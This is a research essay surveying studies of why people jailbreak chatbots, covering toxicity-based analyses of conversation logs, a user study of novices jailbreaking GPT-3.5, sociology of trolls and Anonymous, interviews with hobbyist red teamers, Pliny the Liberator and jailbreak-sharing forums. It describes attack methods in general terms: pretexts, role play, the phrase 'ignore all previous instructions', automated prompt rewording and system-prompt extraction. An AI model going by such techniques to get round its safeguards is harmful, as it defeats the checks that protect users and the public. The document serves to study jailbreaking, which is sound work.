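If safeguards and jailbreakers were in an arms race, users' jailbreak attempts should become more elaborate over time. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) tested this on 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. About nine-tenths came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The rest included chats that people had posted on the website ShareGPT and chats from red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) at the hacker convention DEF CON.

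The researchers identified jailbreaks using software that rates a text's toxicity (how offensive or harmful it is) from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a success if the chatbot's side did too. By this measure, 110,229 conversations, or 5% of the total, were attempts, and a third of those attempts succeeded. These figures are a poor guide to how common jailbreaking is, because they include people who swear at a chatbot and miss people who politely trick it into writing malware.

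To measure complexity, Creo and colleagues compared jailbreak attempts with normal chats in a subsample of 103,981 conversations, looking at length, vocabulary and readability, among other measures. The differences were mostly negligible. Even the largest, in length, was small: someone using length alone to tell a successful attempt from a normal conversation would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The researchers conclude that ordinary users have reached a limit and that fears of an endless arms race are exaggerated.

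Their measures describe the text of a prompt, which is a poor guide to its ingenuity, since a short prompt can contain a clever new trick and anyone can paste in a long one from a forum. The study is also weaker evidence about jailbreaking communities than it might seem. Creo and colleagues treat the DEF CON and ShareGPT users as specialists, but DEF CON was a weekend contest rather than a lasting community, and most of the conversations they sampled from these users weren't jailbreak attempts.

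Changes over time bear more directly on provocation, but only WildChat had dates covering a long enough period to track them. Its users' messages stayed about as toxic and complex from month to month, but the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely remained so, apart from a slight rise in the final month. Creo and colleagues attribute the change to model updates.

If better safeguards provoked people, users' messages might have become more toxic or more elaborate after June 2023, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against a strong, general backlash, because resentful users could have switched to politer tricks that the software would miss. Users also may not have noticed any new restriction, since a reply can be less toxic without being a refusal.

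### Can beginners do it alone?

People who can write working jailbreaks by themselves have less need of a community. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can do this with GPT-3.5. All 92 participants had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below on a ten-point scale, and the researchers called them novices. They called the other half experts.

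The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Each participant then had to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story, in as much detail as possible. They could make any number of attempts but couldn't talk to one another. Half of the novices and half of the experts could also ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and GPT-3.5 refused all of them. Telling it to ignore its restrictions didn't work either. But many novices then found pretexts that worked, including a type the researchers hadn't seen before. Some never succeeded. Experts generally succeeded more often and got more detailed answers, and 41 of them imitated jailbreaks already in circulation. The novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because the novices had no examples to copy.

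People therefore did not need a community to jailbreak GPT-3.5, although knowing other people's jailbreaks probably helped. AI can provide some of that help. Access to ChatGPT made no significant difference to participants' best results, but Yu and colleagues later built a system that used one model to reword failed prompts and another to judge the replies. It turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into ones that produced harmful content.

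Participants knew that jailbreaking was possible, had instructions to do it and received a $15 gift card, so the study measures ability, not whether refusals motivate people. The task was also fairly easy, since GPT-3.5 is now an old model and writing a fake news story takes no specialist knowledge. A lone beginner would probably have far more trouble getting dangerous biological information past a modern classifier.

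That difficulty gives people who want to break stronger safeguards a practical reason to work together, since each can build on what others have found. Stricter safeguards could therefore lead to more organized jailbreaking even if they reduced the total number of attempts and nobody resented them.

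## Ethnographies of trolls and hackers

Jailbreakers may band together because strong safeguards are easier to break with others' help. Sociologists have long proposed that the way authorities respond to rule-breakers also drives them together.

### The theory of deviancy amplification

The British criminologist Leslie Wilkins is usually credited with the idea of deviancy amplification. His *Social deviance* (1965) described a feedback loop in which a small offense draws a harsh response, which leads to more offending and a still harsher response. According to ShortCutsTV's *deviancy amplification powerpoint*, Wilkins intended the loop to predict how behavior would develop as well as to describe it.

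In *Outsiders* (1963), the American sociologist Howard Becker argued that an act becomes deviant only when other people apply a rule to it and treat whoever did it as an outsider. Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) extended this account of labeling to newspapers. It follows the coverage of scuffles between mods and rockers, two British youth groups, at English seaside towns in the 1960s. Reporters exaggerated the fights, which taught young people how a mod or a rocker was supposed to behave at the next one.

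Together, these accounts give a sequence of five steps. The table applies each step to jailbreakers and lists an observation that would count against it.

| Step | What the theory expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Companies or newspapers start treating people who get around refusals as a dangerous group | The group had the same name, habits and targets before outsiders noticed it |
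| Publicity | Coverage attracts recruits and teaches them how a jailbreaker behaves | Recruits arrive no faster after the coverage than before |
| Isolation | Bans cut members off from ordinary users and respectable work | Banned members keep their jobs, friends and other forums |
| Shared identity | Members adopt the label and take pride in it | Members reject the label or ignore it |
| More deviance | Members break more rules, or more serious ones, than similar people whom nobody punished | Their rule-breaking stays level or falls |

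The last step is the hardest to check, because a platform that looks harder for offenders will find more of them. According to *deviance amplification*, Jason Ditton's *Controlology* (1979) treats control as able to operate independently of crime. A rise in account bans may therefore reflect only stricter enforcement, not more offending.

The loop also has no obvious end, although real spirals stop, as when mods and rockers gave up fighting on beaches within a few years. Unless the theory's supporters specify in advance when a spiral will stop, they can explain a rise in offending as amplification and a fall as the end of the spiral.

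### Whitney Phillips among the trolls

In the summer of 2007, Whitney Phillips's 18-year-old brother told her to look at 4chan, a mostly anonymous message board. Trolls, people who upset strangers online for fun, gathered in its busiest section, /b/. Phillips later wrote a doctoral thesis about them and then a book, *This Is Why We Can't Have Nice Things* (2015). *Internet Troll Sub-Culture's Savage Spoofing of Mainstream Media* (2015), an excerpt from the book, describes dozens of formal interviews and thousands of hours of participant observation, in which a researcher joins a group's activities while studying them. Phillips studied only people who called themselves trolls, which excluded most ordinary online bullies.

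Phillips had to become trolls' "friend" on Facebook to watch them. In *This is Why We Can't Have Nice Things* (2015), a review of the book, Brabazon recounts that Phillips invented a profile and saw troll profiles begin to befriend one another almost immediately. Interviews were less dependable. In *Privilege makes them do it* (2015), Phillips told the Los Angeles Times that interviewees would describe childhood abuse or depression and then say they were joking. She also couldn't verify anyone's age, sex or nationality, so she focused on what trolls did.

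Trolls said they did it for the "lulz", their word for amusement at someone else's anger or distress. Outrage was therefore a reward, and news coverage could provide a lot of it. On July 27, 2007, a Fox television station broadcast a report on Anonymous, the name /b/'s users had given themselves as a group. The report called them "hackers on steroids" and an "internet hate machine", and showed stock footage of an exploding van. Phillips (2012), in *The House That Fox Built*, found that trolls immediately adopted both phrases and turned the van into a running joke about police raids. She argues that Fox gave them a blueprint for their behavior and the prospect of more coverage if they followed it.

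In September 2007, users of 4chan's /b/ board circulated a template for a letter warning school principals about a drug supposedly made from fermented sewage. A week later, a Florida sheriff's office sent out an internal memo containing pictures from the hoax. The man who had posted the pictures admitted that his "drug" was flour, water, beer and Nutella. Two local television stations still ran the story in November, though neither had found anyone who had used the drug. The coverage attracted viewers for the stations while giving the trolls exposure and laughs.

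The following year a troll posed as a member of a pedophile network on Oprah Winfrey's message boards. Winfrey read the post out on her show, unaware that it contained a version of Anonymous's motto and a well-known 4chan joke. Within an hour, someone had cut the clip into a music video.

These episodes fit the theory's steps on publicity and shared identity well. They fit the labelling step less well, because people were using Anonymous as a group name by 2006, before the Fox report, and Phillips says that Fox didn't create the group. It's also hard to tell how many recruits the coverage brought. Phillips cites press reports that 4chan had 3.3 million monthly visitors in July 2008 and 8.2 million in March 2010, but both figures come from after the broadcast, so they can't show whether growth sped up. Like r/ChatGPTJailbreak's membership, 4chan's audience might have grown anyway.

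*The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a later work by Phillips, draws on fifty interviews, mainly with reporters, to examine how far-right groups used press coverage to reach new audiences. She advises reporters to ask whether a story has already spread beyond the community where it began, because covering one that hasn't will spread it. By that test, a newspaper would ignore a jailbreak known only to members of a forum but would cover one that led a government to take a model offline.

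Not covering an attack also has drawbacks. When hackers put stolen photographs and racist images on the actress Leslie Jones's website in 2016, Phillips told Motherboard that "we can't not comment on stories like this", even though commenting would spread the material. In her interviews, reporters described how they thought their work had affected extremist groups. Measuring the effect would require comparing groups that received coverage with similar groups that didn't.

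### Mocked memorials on Facebook

Phillips also watched Facebook delete pages and close accounts in response to "RIP trolls," who posted cruel jokes and pictures on pages commemorating the dead. Bans were so common, according to Inside Higher Ed, that trolls had an abbreviation for them and kept spare profiles and email addresses ready. They had friendships and meeting places, and could recognize one another under new names. Facebook also closed Phillips's account because she had befriended trolls, but restored it when she appealed.

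At first, the only effect of the bans seems to have been that trolls learned to prepare for them, but memorial trolling later declined. After a shooting at Virginia Tech on December 8, 2011, Inside Higher Ed's columnist searched Facebook for memorials and found one page, with no activity after its creation. Phillips told him that there would have been 50 a year earlier, and attributed the change to Facebook's automatic removals. In its introduction to a 2015 interview with her, Motherboard also reported that memorial trolling had died down because of better tools on the platform.

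A troll with a spare profile could return to Facebook within minutes of a ban, but had nothing to do there if Facebook had removed the pages. Facebook could remove them because it owned the site where trolls found their targets. An AI company has that kind of control over its own chatbot but not over Reddit or Discord, and it can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

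The evidence for the decline is thin. It consists of one columnist's search after one shooting, Phillips's own impression and a sentence in a magazine. Nobody counted the trolls or checked whether they had moved elsewhere. An Australian court had also just sentenced a man to three years over images he posted on pages for two murdered children, so Facebook wasn't acting alone. Trolling in general was changing too. *Laughing out loud* (van der Nagel, 2015) reports that Phillips dates trolling's "golden years" to 2008–2011 and calls the next four years a transition.

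Memorial trolling may also have been unusually easy to suppress, because it had little support even among trolls. The Center for Digital Ethics & Policy notes that many of them found it distasteful and refused to do it. Still, if Facebook's removals had set off an amplification spiral, memorial trolling should have increased, but both Phillips and Motherboard describe a decline.

### Anonymous and the Church of Scientology

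The best-known case of backfire began with a video of the actor Tom Cruise praising Scientology. The Church of Scientology made it for internal use, and its lawyers got copies removed from several websites before the gossip site Gawker posted it on January 15, 2008, and refused to take it down. According to *the following post is [about] anonymous* (2008), published on the media scholar Henry Jenkins's blog, the church's efforts to suppress the video enraged part of Anonymous, who saw them as censorship.

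Someone on /b/ proposed retaliation. Anonymous flooded the church's websites with traffic to knock them offline, and on January 21 a video declaring war on Scientology appeared on YouTube. Hack_Curio's *The Birth of Anonymous* describes how a handful of people who were already trolling the church made the video in one evening. The video had more than two million views by the time MediaShift (2008) wrote about it in February. On February 10, hundreds of people protested outside Scientology centers across the United States, many wearing the Guy Fawkes masks that became Anonymous's emblem.

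City Hub's *Protesters Anonymous* reports that Anonymous held its twelfth monthly protest in January 2009 and that the campaign was still growing. Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist who studied Anonymous for years in its chat rooms and at its protests, gave a talk in 2011 called *I did it for the Lulz! but I stayed for the outrage*. The title describes a change of motive. People can join for a joke and stay because of what the authorities do next, and surveys of first-time jailbreakers would miss that change.

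An attempt at suppression thus helped turn pranksters into an organized movement in less than a month. However, geeks had been protesting against Scientology for nearly two decades, according to Coleman (2010) in *Old & New Net Wars Over Free Speech, Freedom & Secrecy*. Norton's *Why Do Anonymous Geeks Hate Scientologists?* reports Coleman's view that the church was their perfect nemesis, because it seemed to use technology for control and had a long record of suing its critics. A takedown notice from a less hated organization might not have provoked any response.

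The church's earlier removals hadn't started a movement either. They had worked, and few people knew about them. Anonymous mobilized over a removal that had visibly failed, since the video was still online. That fits Laurin and colleagues' finding that people resist restrictions they think they can beat, although the events came so close together that the earlier removals may also have added to the anger.

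The protests fit the last step of deviancy amplification poorly. The group grew, but it moved from illegal attacks on websites toward legal demonstrations and leafleting. A crackdown on jailbreakers could have a similar result if they responded by campaigning for looser safeguards instead of writing more jailbreaks.

### The arrests of 2011 and 2012

Some members of Anonymous later returned to breaking the law. In December 2010, its supporters attacked PayPal's website after the company stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks. The FBI arrested 14 people over the attack in July 2011. It had already arrested Hector Monsegur, known as Sabu, who led LulzSec, a small hacking crew that grew out of Anonymous. Monsegur agreed to inform on his associates. In March 2012, prosecutors revealed his role and announced charges against several of them, including Jeremy Hammond, who later received a ten-year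 sentence.

Hacking continued between the two rounds of arrests. Hammond broke into Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, in December 2011. This is weak evidence that the arrests backfired, because Monsegur was in contact with Hammond throughout and was reporting to the FBI. Hackers might respond differently to arrests when no informant is steering or watching them from inside.

In March 2012, hackers using the Anonymous name retaliated for the arrests by defacing the website of Panda Security, a company they accused of helping the police. The arrests still broke up LulzSec and gave other hackers a reason to distrust their collaborators, since one of the most admired hackers had been an informer.

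The wider movement survived. The P2P Foundation's *Gabriella Coleman on Understanding Anonymous* describes it as "multitudinous, prolific, and unpredictable" by 2012, with operations from Brazil to the Philippines. But this comes from an event description written to attract an audience. Anyone could also use the Anonymous name, so the people behind a new operation in Manila could all be unaware of Hammond. The name's survival is therefore weak evidence that the arrests hardened the people who had used it before.

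Jailbreaking communities also depend on a few skilled people, and losing them could hurt these communities as it hurt LulzSec. But a published prompt keeps circulating after its author leaves. Penalties are also lighter for most jailbreakers, who risk only losing an account they can replace, whereas Hammond went to prison for his hacking.

### Credit among hackers and pirates

Posts on /b/ were anonymous and most threads disappeared within an hour, so trolls there could hardly build personal reputations. A joke lasted only if other people copied it. Phillips found that users were quick to shame or punish anyone who revealed their own identity. An organized group can evidently persist without giving its members individual status, although they may still enjoy belonging to something notorious.

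Software pirates run a much more formal system. Since the 1980s, groups in what they call "the Scene" have competed to remove the copy protection from programs and release them for free. Being first matters most, and a second group's copy of the same program usually earns no credit. In 1995, a group called DrinkOrDie became famous for releasing Windows 95 about two weeks before Microsoft did. Crackers also earn more respect for breaking difficult protection. Each release comes with a text file that names the group and often greets its friends. Groups despise those who sell releases or pass off someone else's crack as their own.

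These rules reward speed and skill, and pirates can follow them without hating software companies. Free software programmers follow some of the same rules, though they have no copy protection to break. Eric Raymond's essay *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998) describes their world as a gift culture, where people gain standing by what they give away and removing someone's name from a project's credits is a serious offense.

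The history of the Scene provides something close to a test of whether such groups need an opponent. Crackers used to add short animated introductions to pirated games to advertise their groups. Some of the people who made them lost interest in piracy and began competing over the animations alone, in what became known as the demoscene. They kept the group names, the rivalry and the pride in doing difficult things on weak machines, but no longer had an opponent. Copy protection had first brought them together, but a hard puzzle and a knowledgeable audience were enough to keep them going.

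A hostile authority can still change how a group behaves. Phillips quotes Douglas Thomas's study of hackers in the early 1990s, which found that the public had learned to expect the worst of hackers, and that hackers often played up to this image even when their exploits were harmless pranks. The Scientology protesters had no puzzle to solve, and without the church they would have had nothing to protest about.

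If jailbreakers' norms of credit resemble those of the pirates, friendlier refusals won't do much to reduce organized jailbreaking, because breaking a stronger safeguard will earn more credit however politely the model declines. If jailbreakers are more like the Scientology protesters, the company's conduct matters more than the difficulty of its safeguards. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same people work as hard when a company invites them to attack its model, and whether they bother with an easy safeguard when they dislike the company behind it.

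### Doubts about the fieldwork

Ethnographers tend to study groups that lasted. They can't spend 2,000 hours in a forum that fell apart after its first ban, and they are unlikely to choose a group that never got beyond a few angry posts. Anonymous and /b/ became worth studying partly because they had survived hostility. Anyone who looked only at such groups would conclude that crackdowns strengthen communities, even if most crackdowns destroy them.

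Members also have reasons to describe themselves favorably. Some RIP trolls told Phillips that they left bereaved families alone and went after "grief tourists", strangers they thought were only pretending to mourn. Others said they were criticizing news media for caring more about the deaths of pretty white girls. Inside Higher Ed's columnist found more malice than principle in this. Brabazon thinks Phillips "went native", and prefers Gresham Sykes and David Matza's 1957 explanation that delinquents use ready-made excuses to set aside rules they would otherwise respect. The journalist Adrian Chen similarly accused Coleman of being too close to Anonymous to see some of its faults.

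The same suspicion should apply to jailbreakers who say that censorship provoked them. Defending free speech is a more flattering motive than boredom or a wish for pornography, and someone may adopt it only after jailbreaking has become a habit. Their behavior before a restriction appeared is better evidence of whether it provoked them than the reasons they gave afterward.

Trolls also differ from jailbreakers in what they want. Trolls need somebody to get upset, so they get nothing if everybody ignores them. An essay published by Fitzcarraldo Editions describes how trolls found it funnier the angrier a bereaved family became. Most jailbreakers want a story, a piece of information or the satisfaction of beating the safeguard, and they can get all of these without hurting anyone or being noticed. Phillips's advice to withhold attention should therefore work best on people who post screenshots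 to embarrass a company, and hardly at all on those who jailbreak in private.

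## Interviews with people who jailbreak language models

The most direct evidence of why people take up jailbreaking seriously comes from their own accounts, though they may describe their motives too favorably. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski collected 28 such accounts in December 2022 and January 2023, starting within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

### Who took part

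Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in discussing and demonstrating jailbreaking online, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Some participants worked for technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Others included students, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. Half had a graduate degree, and 24 were men.

The study's acknowledgments list 26 of the 28 interviewees by name or online handle, including the programmer Simon Willison. People who agree to be named are unlikely to be using jailbreaks for anything they would want to hide.

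The interviews took place by video call and lasted 57 minutes on average. Participants described what they did and why, and those who were willing shared their screens and explained their thinking as they attacked a model. The researchers explained the aims of the study only afterward, which made it harder for participants to tailor their answers.

The study uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them instead of testing one they already have. Inie and colleagues attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages and sorted the tags into 16 categories. They stopped at 28 interviews because the later ones were adding little. One interviewee also helped analyze the transcripts. This was evidently Stray, who is listed as an author and thanked as a participant.

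Grounded theory works well for finding motives but not for measuring how common they are. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid numbers on principle. In their paper, "most" participants means more than 14 people, "many" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6.

Participants didn't agree on a name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and only two called it jailbreaking, while others preferred "scrying" or "spellcasting". The researchers settled on red teaming, although that term usually implies the owner's consent and most of these people were doing it in their own time. They identified five characteristics:

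- it seeks out a model's limits
- it isn't malicious
- people write the prompts by hand
- they build on one another's work
- they have an "alchemist mindset", mixing ingredients to see what happens without knowing why it works

The first characteristic is close to the trivial sense in which restrictions cause jailbreaking, since one participant defined red teaming as getting a model to do what its creators did not want. The second partly reflects whom the researchers chose to study. They included only people who shared their methods openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. Someone who wanted malware or private erotica had little chance of being interviewed, so the study can't show that jailbreakers in general mean no harm.

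### Curiosity, fun and worry

Inie and colleagues sort the reasons people gave into five motives. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether each motive is a reaction to being restricted.

| Motive | What participants described | Reaction to a restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Wondering whether a model would do something, then losing an hour or two to trial and error | No, though a limit can raise the question |
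| Fun | Playing games with the model and getting absurd stories out of it | No, though many of the games need a forbidden answer |
| Concern about harm | Showing the public that safeguards fail | Partly: a reaction to claims that the safeguards work |
| Professional interest | Pay, keeping up with the field, hoping to get hired | No |
| Social credit | Adding something valuable to a discussion, or going viral | No |

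None of the five reasons is defiance or dislike of censorship. This absence is more informative than in Grosse and Ebert's survey, where respondents chose from a list that left out defiance, because the interviewees could answer however they liked. Most of them, including one who asked "Does it need a purpose?", were jailbreaking simply for fun.

Inie and colleagues published a full list of tags with their study in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025. Of the 33 tags filed under motivation, only "getting around block" and "limit-testing" plainly refer to a limit, and neither implies anger. But the researchers left the tags "censorship" and "unwanted safety" in a group outside any category. Participants evidently talked about these subjects, but the researchers didn't treat them as motives.

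Restrictions also made jailbreaking fun by giving people a target. Participants described games of getting a model to explain how to raise the dead, prescribe human flesh as a cure or plan the conversion of the world into paper clips. One participant set these challenges for friends and family. Nobody needed the answers, but the model normally refuses to give them, so everyone can see who has won. A visible refusal can therefore lead people who feel no resentment to jailbreak a model, and a politer refusal would be just as good a target.

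The same people also had fun with the models when they weren't trying to get past a restriction. One wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, a character from Tolkien, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. When that didn't work out, the participant asked for a story in which the two discussed their inner feelings, and found it much more entertaining than a fight. Another made the harmless request that ChatGPT rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the resulting tweet. If every safeguard had disappeared in January 2023, some of these people would probably have kept playing with the models and posting the results.

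Concern about harm is the motive closest to the claim that visible safeguards provoke jailbreaking. One participant didn't want Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or anyone else to believe that the company had its AI under control, and wanted people to see how quickly it broke down against a clever opponent. The participant objected to overconfidence and didn't much care whether chatbots said racist things. A company that advertises a strong safeguard gives such people something to disprove. The same safeguard might attract fewer of them if the company didn't publicize it, but only until they noticed it.

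These interviews give no more support to demand for blocked content as a motive than to defiance. Participants mentioned methamphetamine recipes, but as a goal in a game. In Grosse and Ebert's sample of ordinary users, by contrast, people were about as likely to want particular information as entertainment. The difference may come from who talks to researchers, since someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for its answers has no reason to publish the method.

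### Sharing and credit

The interviewees' community was small and informal. One participant said its active core was a dozen people on Twitter, who swapped ideas in group chats and built on them as improv comedians do. Others used Reddit, Discord and Slack. Professional red teamers had an invitation-only Slack group open to people from any employer. Members of one professional team had started with a methodical academic framework, but started over and copied what Twitter users were doing.

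Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or results. The group's knowledge was scattered across screenshots and posts, and a few people collected and annotated examples for everyone else.

One of these collectors worried that the interviewer was giving them credit for the examples in their blog post. Most were other people's, and the participant pointed out that the screenshots showed whose they were. Inie and colleagues found that participants generally refused to take credit for others' ideas.

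People who decline credit for someone else's work may still want credit for their own. Software pirates care about credit, which is why they despise people who pass off another group's crack as their own. When the interviewers asked about outside rewards, many participants mentioned social credit. The jailbreakers' norms at this stage look more like those of free software programmers than those of pirates. The argument about status requires that people get more credit for breaking harder safeguards, and the study doesn't show whether they did.

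The interviews are more informative about crackdowns. Only one participant had received negative feedback for posting jailbreaks, and only once, from a critic who complained that publicizing them was turning jailbreaking into "a new passion". AI companies were using the participants' public collections and urgently needed to hire people with their skills. Deviancy amplification starts when outsiders treat rule-breakers as a dangerous group, and almost nobody was treating the participants that way. Even without a crackdown, they had formed a community with meeting places, shared jokes and norms about credit. Later crackdowns may still have affected jailbreaking communities.

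### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, describes a motive that hardly appears in the study. Pliny posts under a pseudonym on X and regularly announces a jailbreak within hours of a major model's release. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 one morning in May 2024, and by 2:29 that afternoon Pliny had posted a prompt for "liberating" it.

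Pliny gave reasons for jailbreaking models in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), conducted by direct message. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny wrote, adding that a prohibition could bring on obsessive persistence. Pliny also said that each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. These reasons closely resemble reactance as Brehm described it, and the sense of victory is also a reason to prefer difficult targets. Pliny said that no company had ever fully patched any of the jailbreaks, and Laurin and colleagues' results suggest that someone who believes this would respond to restrictions with defiance.

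Pliny said in the same interview that other aims were to show people what current AI can do, persuade them that guardrails are mostly futile, and unlock useful or enjoyable things such as humor, songs and medical or financial analysis. Pliny also thought that taking off AI's "chains" would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely, and that public jailbreaking did part of the companies' work for them.

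Pliny objects to the guardrails themselves, so a company could do little to satisfy Pliny by rewording its refusals. Hiding the guardrails wouldn't help much either, because Pliny says that one of Pliny's strongest skills is extracting system prompts, the instructions that a company gives its model and normally keeps from users.

The talk of liberation also assumes that there is a freer model underneath the restrictions. Ackles and Whitson (2026) call this misleading in *Blind Compliance*, because jailbreaks based on role play give the model a new character to act out and don't uncover a true self. Many of the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted the model to obey, not to be free. One talked of subjugating AI agents and later asked the researchers not to attach a name to the remark. People evidently jailbreak chatbots in much the same way whether they believe they are freeing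 them or commanding them, so the language of liberation is a poor guide to why a whole community jailbreaks.

According to VentureBeat, Pliny launched a Discord server for jailbreakers in May 2023. Its first members were a handful of Twitter friends who had noticed Pliny's posts, and they set one another challenges for fun. The timeline is uncertain because Pliny also claimed to have started jailbreaking only about nine months before the 2024 interview, which would be after the server opened. Punishment had little to do with the community's start. AI companies had sent Pliny warnings but never a ban, and those that had been in touch were, Pliny wrote, "quite impressed".

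By the end of 2025 Pliny was also helping to lead a more selective group, BT6. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, describes it as a collective of 28 hackers committed to openness and open-source work. Latent Space says the group vets members for skill and integrity, so admission confers some status.

The podcast also reports that Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic to break its safeguards. Someone who only wanted a hard puzzle might have accepted, so the refusal fits defiance or principle better than curiosity. But people may also decline a contest because of its terms, such as whether they can publish what they find.

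Even if dislike of prohibitions explains why Pliny started jailbreaking models, fame and money may help explain why Pliny continued. Pliny was already doing some paid red teaming in 2024. *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, a blog post, reports that *TIME* put Pliny on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI and that the investor Marc Andreessen provided an unrestricted grant.

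Journalists interviewed Pliny because Pliny was famous, and people who jailbreak out of mild curiosity don't get invited onto podcasts. This one example shows that defiance can motivate a very productive jailbreaker, but it doesn't show how many others share that motive.

### Exposing suspected bots

Some people use similar prompts without wanting anything from the model or its maker. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* builds its argument around a widely shared screenshot of an exchange about the war in Ukraine. An account with a Russian flag as its picture posts about the war, and another user tells it to drop its instructions and asks for a cupcake recipe. The account supplies one, apparently revealing that it is automated.

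Nobody has verified the screenshot, and the paper contains no interviews, so it identifies a possible motive without showing that many people have it. It also uses the word "jailbreak" loosely, since no safeguard forbids cupcake recipes. The user overrides the instructions of whoever runs the bot.

A participant in the study by Inie and colleagues described people also using the same trick to troll others, by getting social media bots to say rude things to them.

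### Since early 2023

The interviews took place before the stronger classifiers and the crackdowns of 2025 and 2026. Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot, and many of the techniques that participants demonstrated had stopped working by the time the final version of the study was published. Most amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One professional couldn't recall the team ever failing to make a model misbehave.

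Jailbreaking for fun depends on quick success. If breaking a classifier takes weeks, casual jailbreakers may quit, leaving those who are paid, stubborn or angry. Defiance would then be more common among the remaining jailbreakers even if no individual had become more defiant. This change in membership would make it look as though stricter safeguards had radicalized the community.

There are signs of more individual authorship. Ackles and Whitson report that the creator of a popular jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude distributes it under a pseudonym, on a personal website as well as on forums, and presents it as a response to Claude's training. One would expect this if breaking stronger safeguards brought more credit, but it is again a single case.

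No interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed up on this one. Recent academic work on jailbreaking culture has tended to analyze prompts. For example, Ackles and Whitson study one closely, and *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics* (2026) analyzes jailbreaks as a creative practice. A prompt can show how its author approached the task, but not whether a refusal or a ban made the author more determined. Most of the original 28 interviewees are publicly named, so researchers could re-interview them and ask whether they stopped or carried on, and what had changed since the first interviews.

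## Measurements of forums that share jailbreaks

One of the jailbreakers interviewed in early 2023 estimated that the hobby's active core was a dozen people on Twitter. Shen and colleagues counted hundreds of accounts that had posted jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and prompt-trading websites by the end of that year. The models in their study are now obsolete, but the study gives a baseline for judging what has changed since.

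### The first year

The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, using three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if users had tagged it as one or if it came from a place devoted to jailbreaks, and 1,405 prompts met these criteria.

| Where | All prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1,055 | 425 |
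| Discord | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 216 | 2 |

Jailbreaks made up about 40% of the prompts from Reddit and Discord but only 4% of those from websites. This gap is weak evidence of a difference between the platforms, because the researchers deliberately looked for jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord. On r/ChatGPT, for example, they collected only posts with a jailbreak tag.

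The 131 "jailbreak communities" in the study are groups of similar prompts, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character changes it takes to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough and used a standard algorithm to find sets with many links among them. Two strangers who copied the same prompt and renamed its main character would therefore end up in the same community, while someone who wrote two very different jailbreaks would end up in two.

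About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters averaged two accounts and 42 days of circulation, while the 11 largest averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt jailbreaks that work, and that those that fail to spread soon disappear. A long-lived cluster therefore shows that a text stayed useful, but the people who posted it may never have spoken to one another.

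### Signs of organization

The accounts provide better evidence of organization than the clusters. Most of the 803 accounts shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept improving and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If none of those prompts were counted twice, those 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, produced about 18% of the jailbreaks. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner also joined discussions of strategy and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

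People like this could hold a jailbreaking community together. But the study doesn't map who replied to whom, so it can't show whether the 28 accounts belonged to one group, several groups or none.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One large cluster from Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found users explicitly asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

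This secrecy is the clearest sign of a shared norm in the data, and it developed in response to the companies. If OpenAI blocks a jailbreak once it becomes widely known, people who want to keep using it have a reason to hide it. So enforcement can push jailbreakers into closed groups without making them angry. Secrecy also limits how many people can use the jailbreak, so the groups may become more close-knit while total jailbreaking falls. The hobbyists in the interviews, however, published their methods freely.

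Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, with FlowGPT, a site where users post and find prompts, the largest source. Shen and colleagues noticed that some users had begun offering a jailbreak and a model together as a service, and that forums increasingly served to promote these services. Someone who can open a ready-made character on a website doesn't need to join a group or learn its customs.

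The shift may have been smaller than it looks. Three of the six Discord servers supplied no prompts after September 2023. The study followed a fixed list of places, so it would have missed any members who moved to new servers.

### Safeguard updates and user growth

Jailbreaks also got longer during 2023, with peaks in June, September and November. OpenAI updated ChatGPT and its security features in all three months, so people may have been putting more work into beating stronger safeguards.

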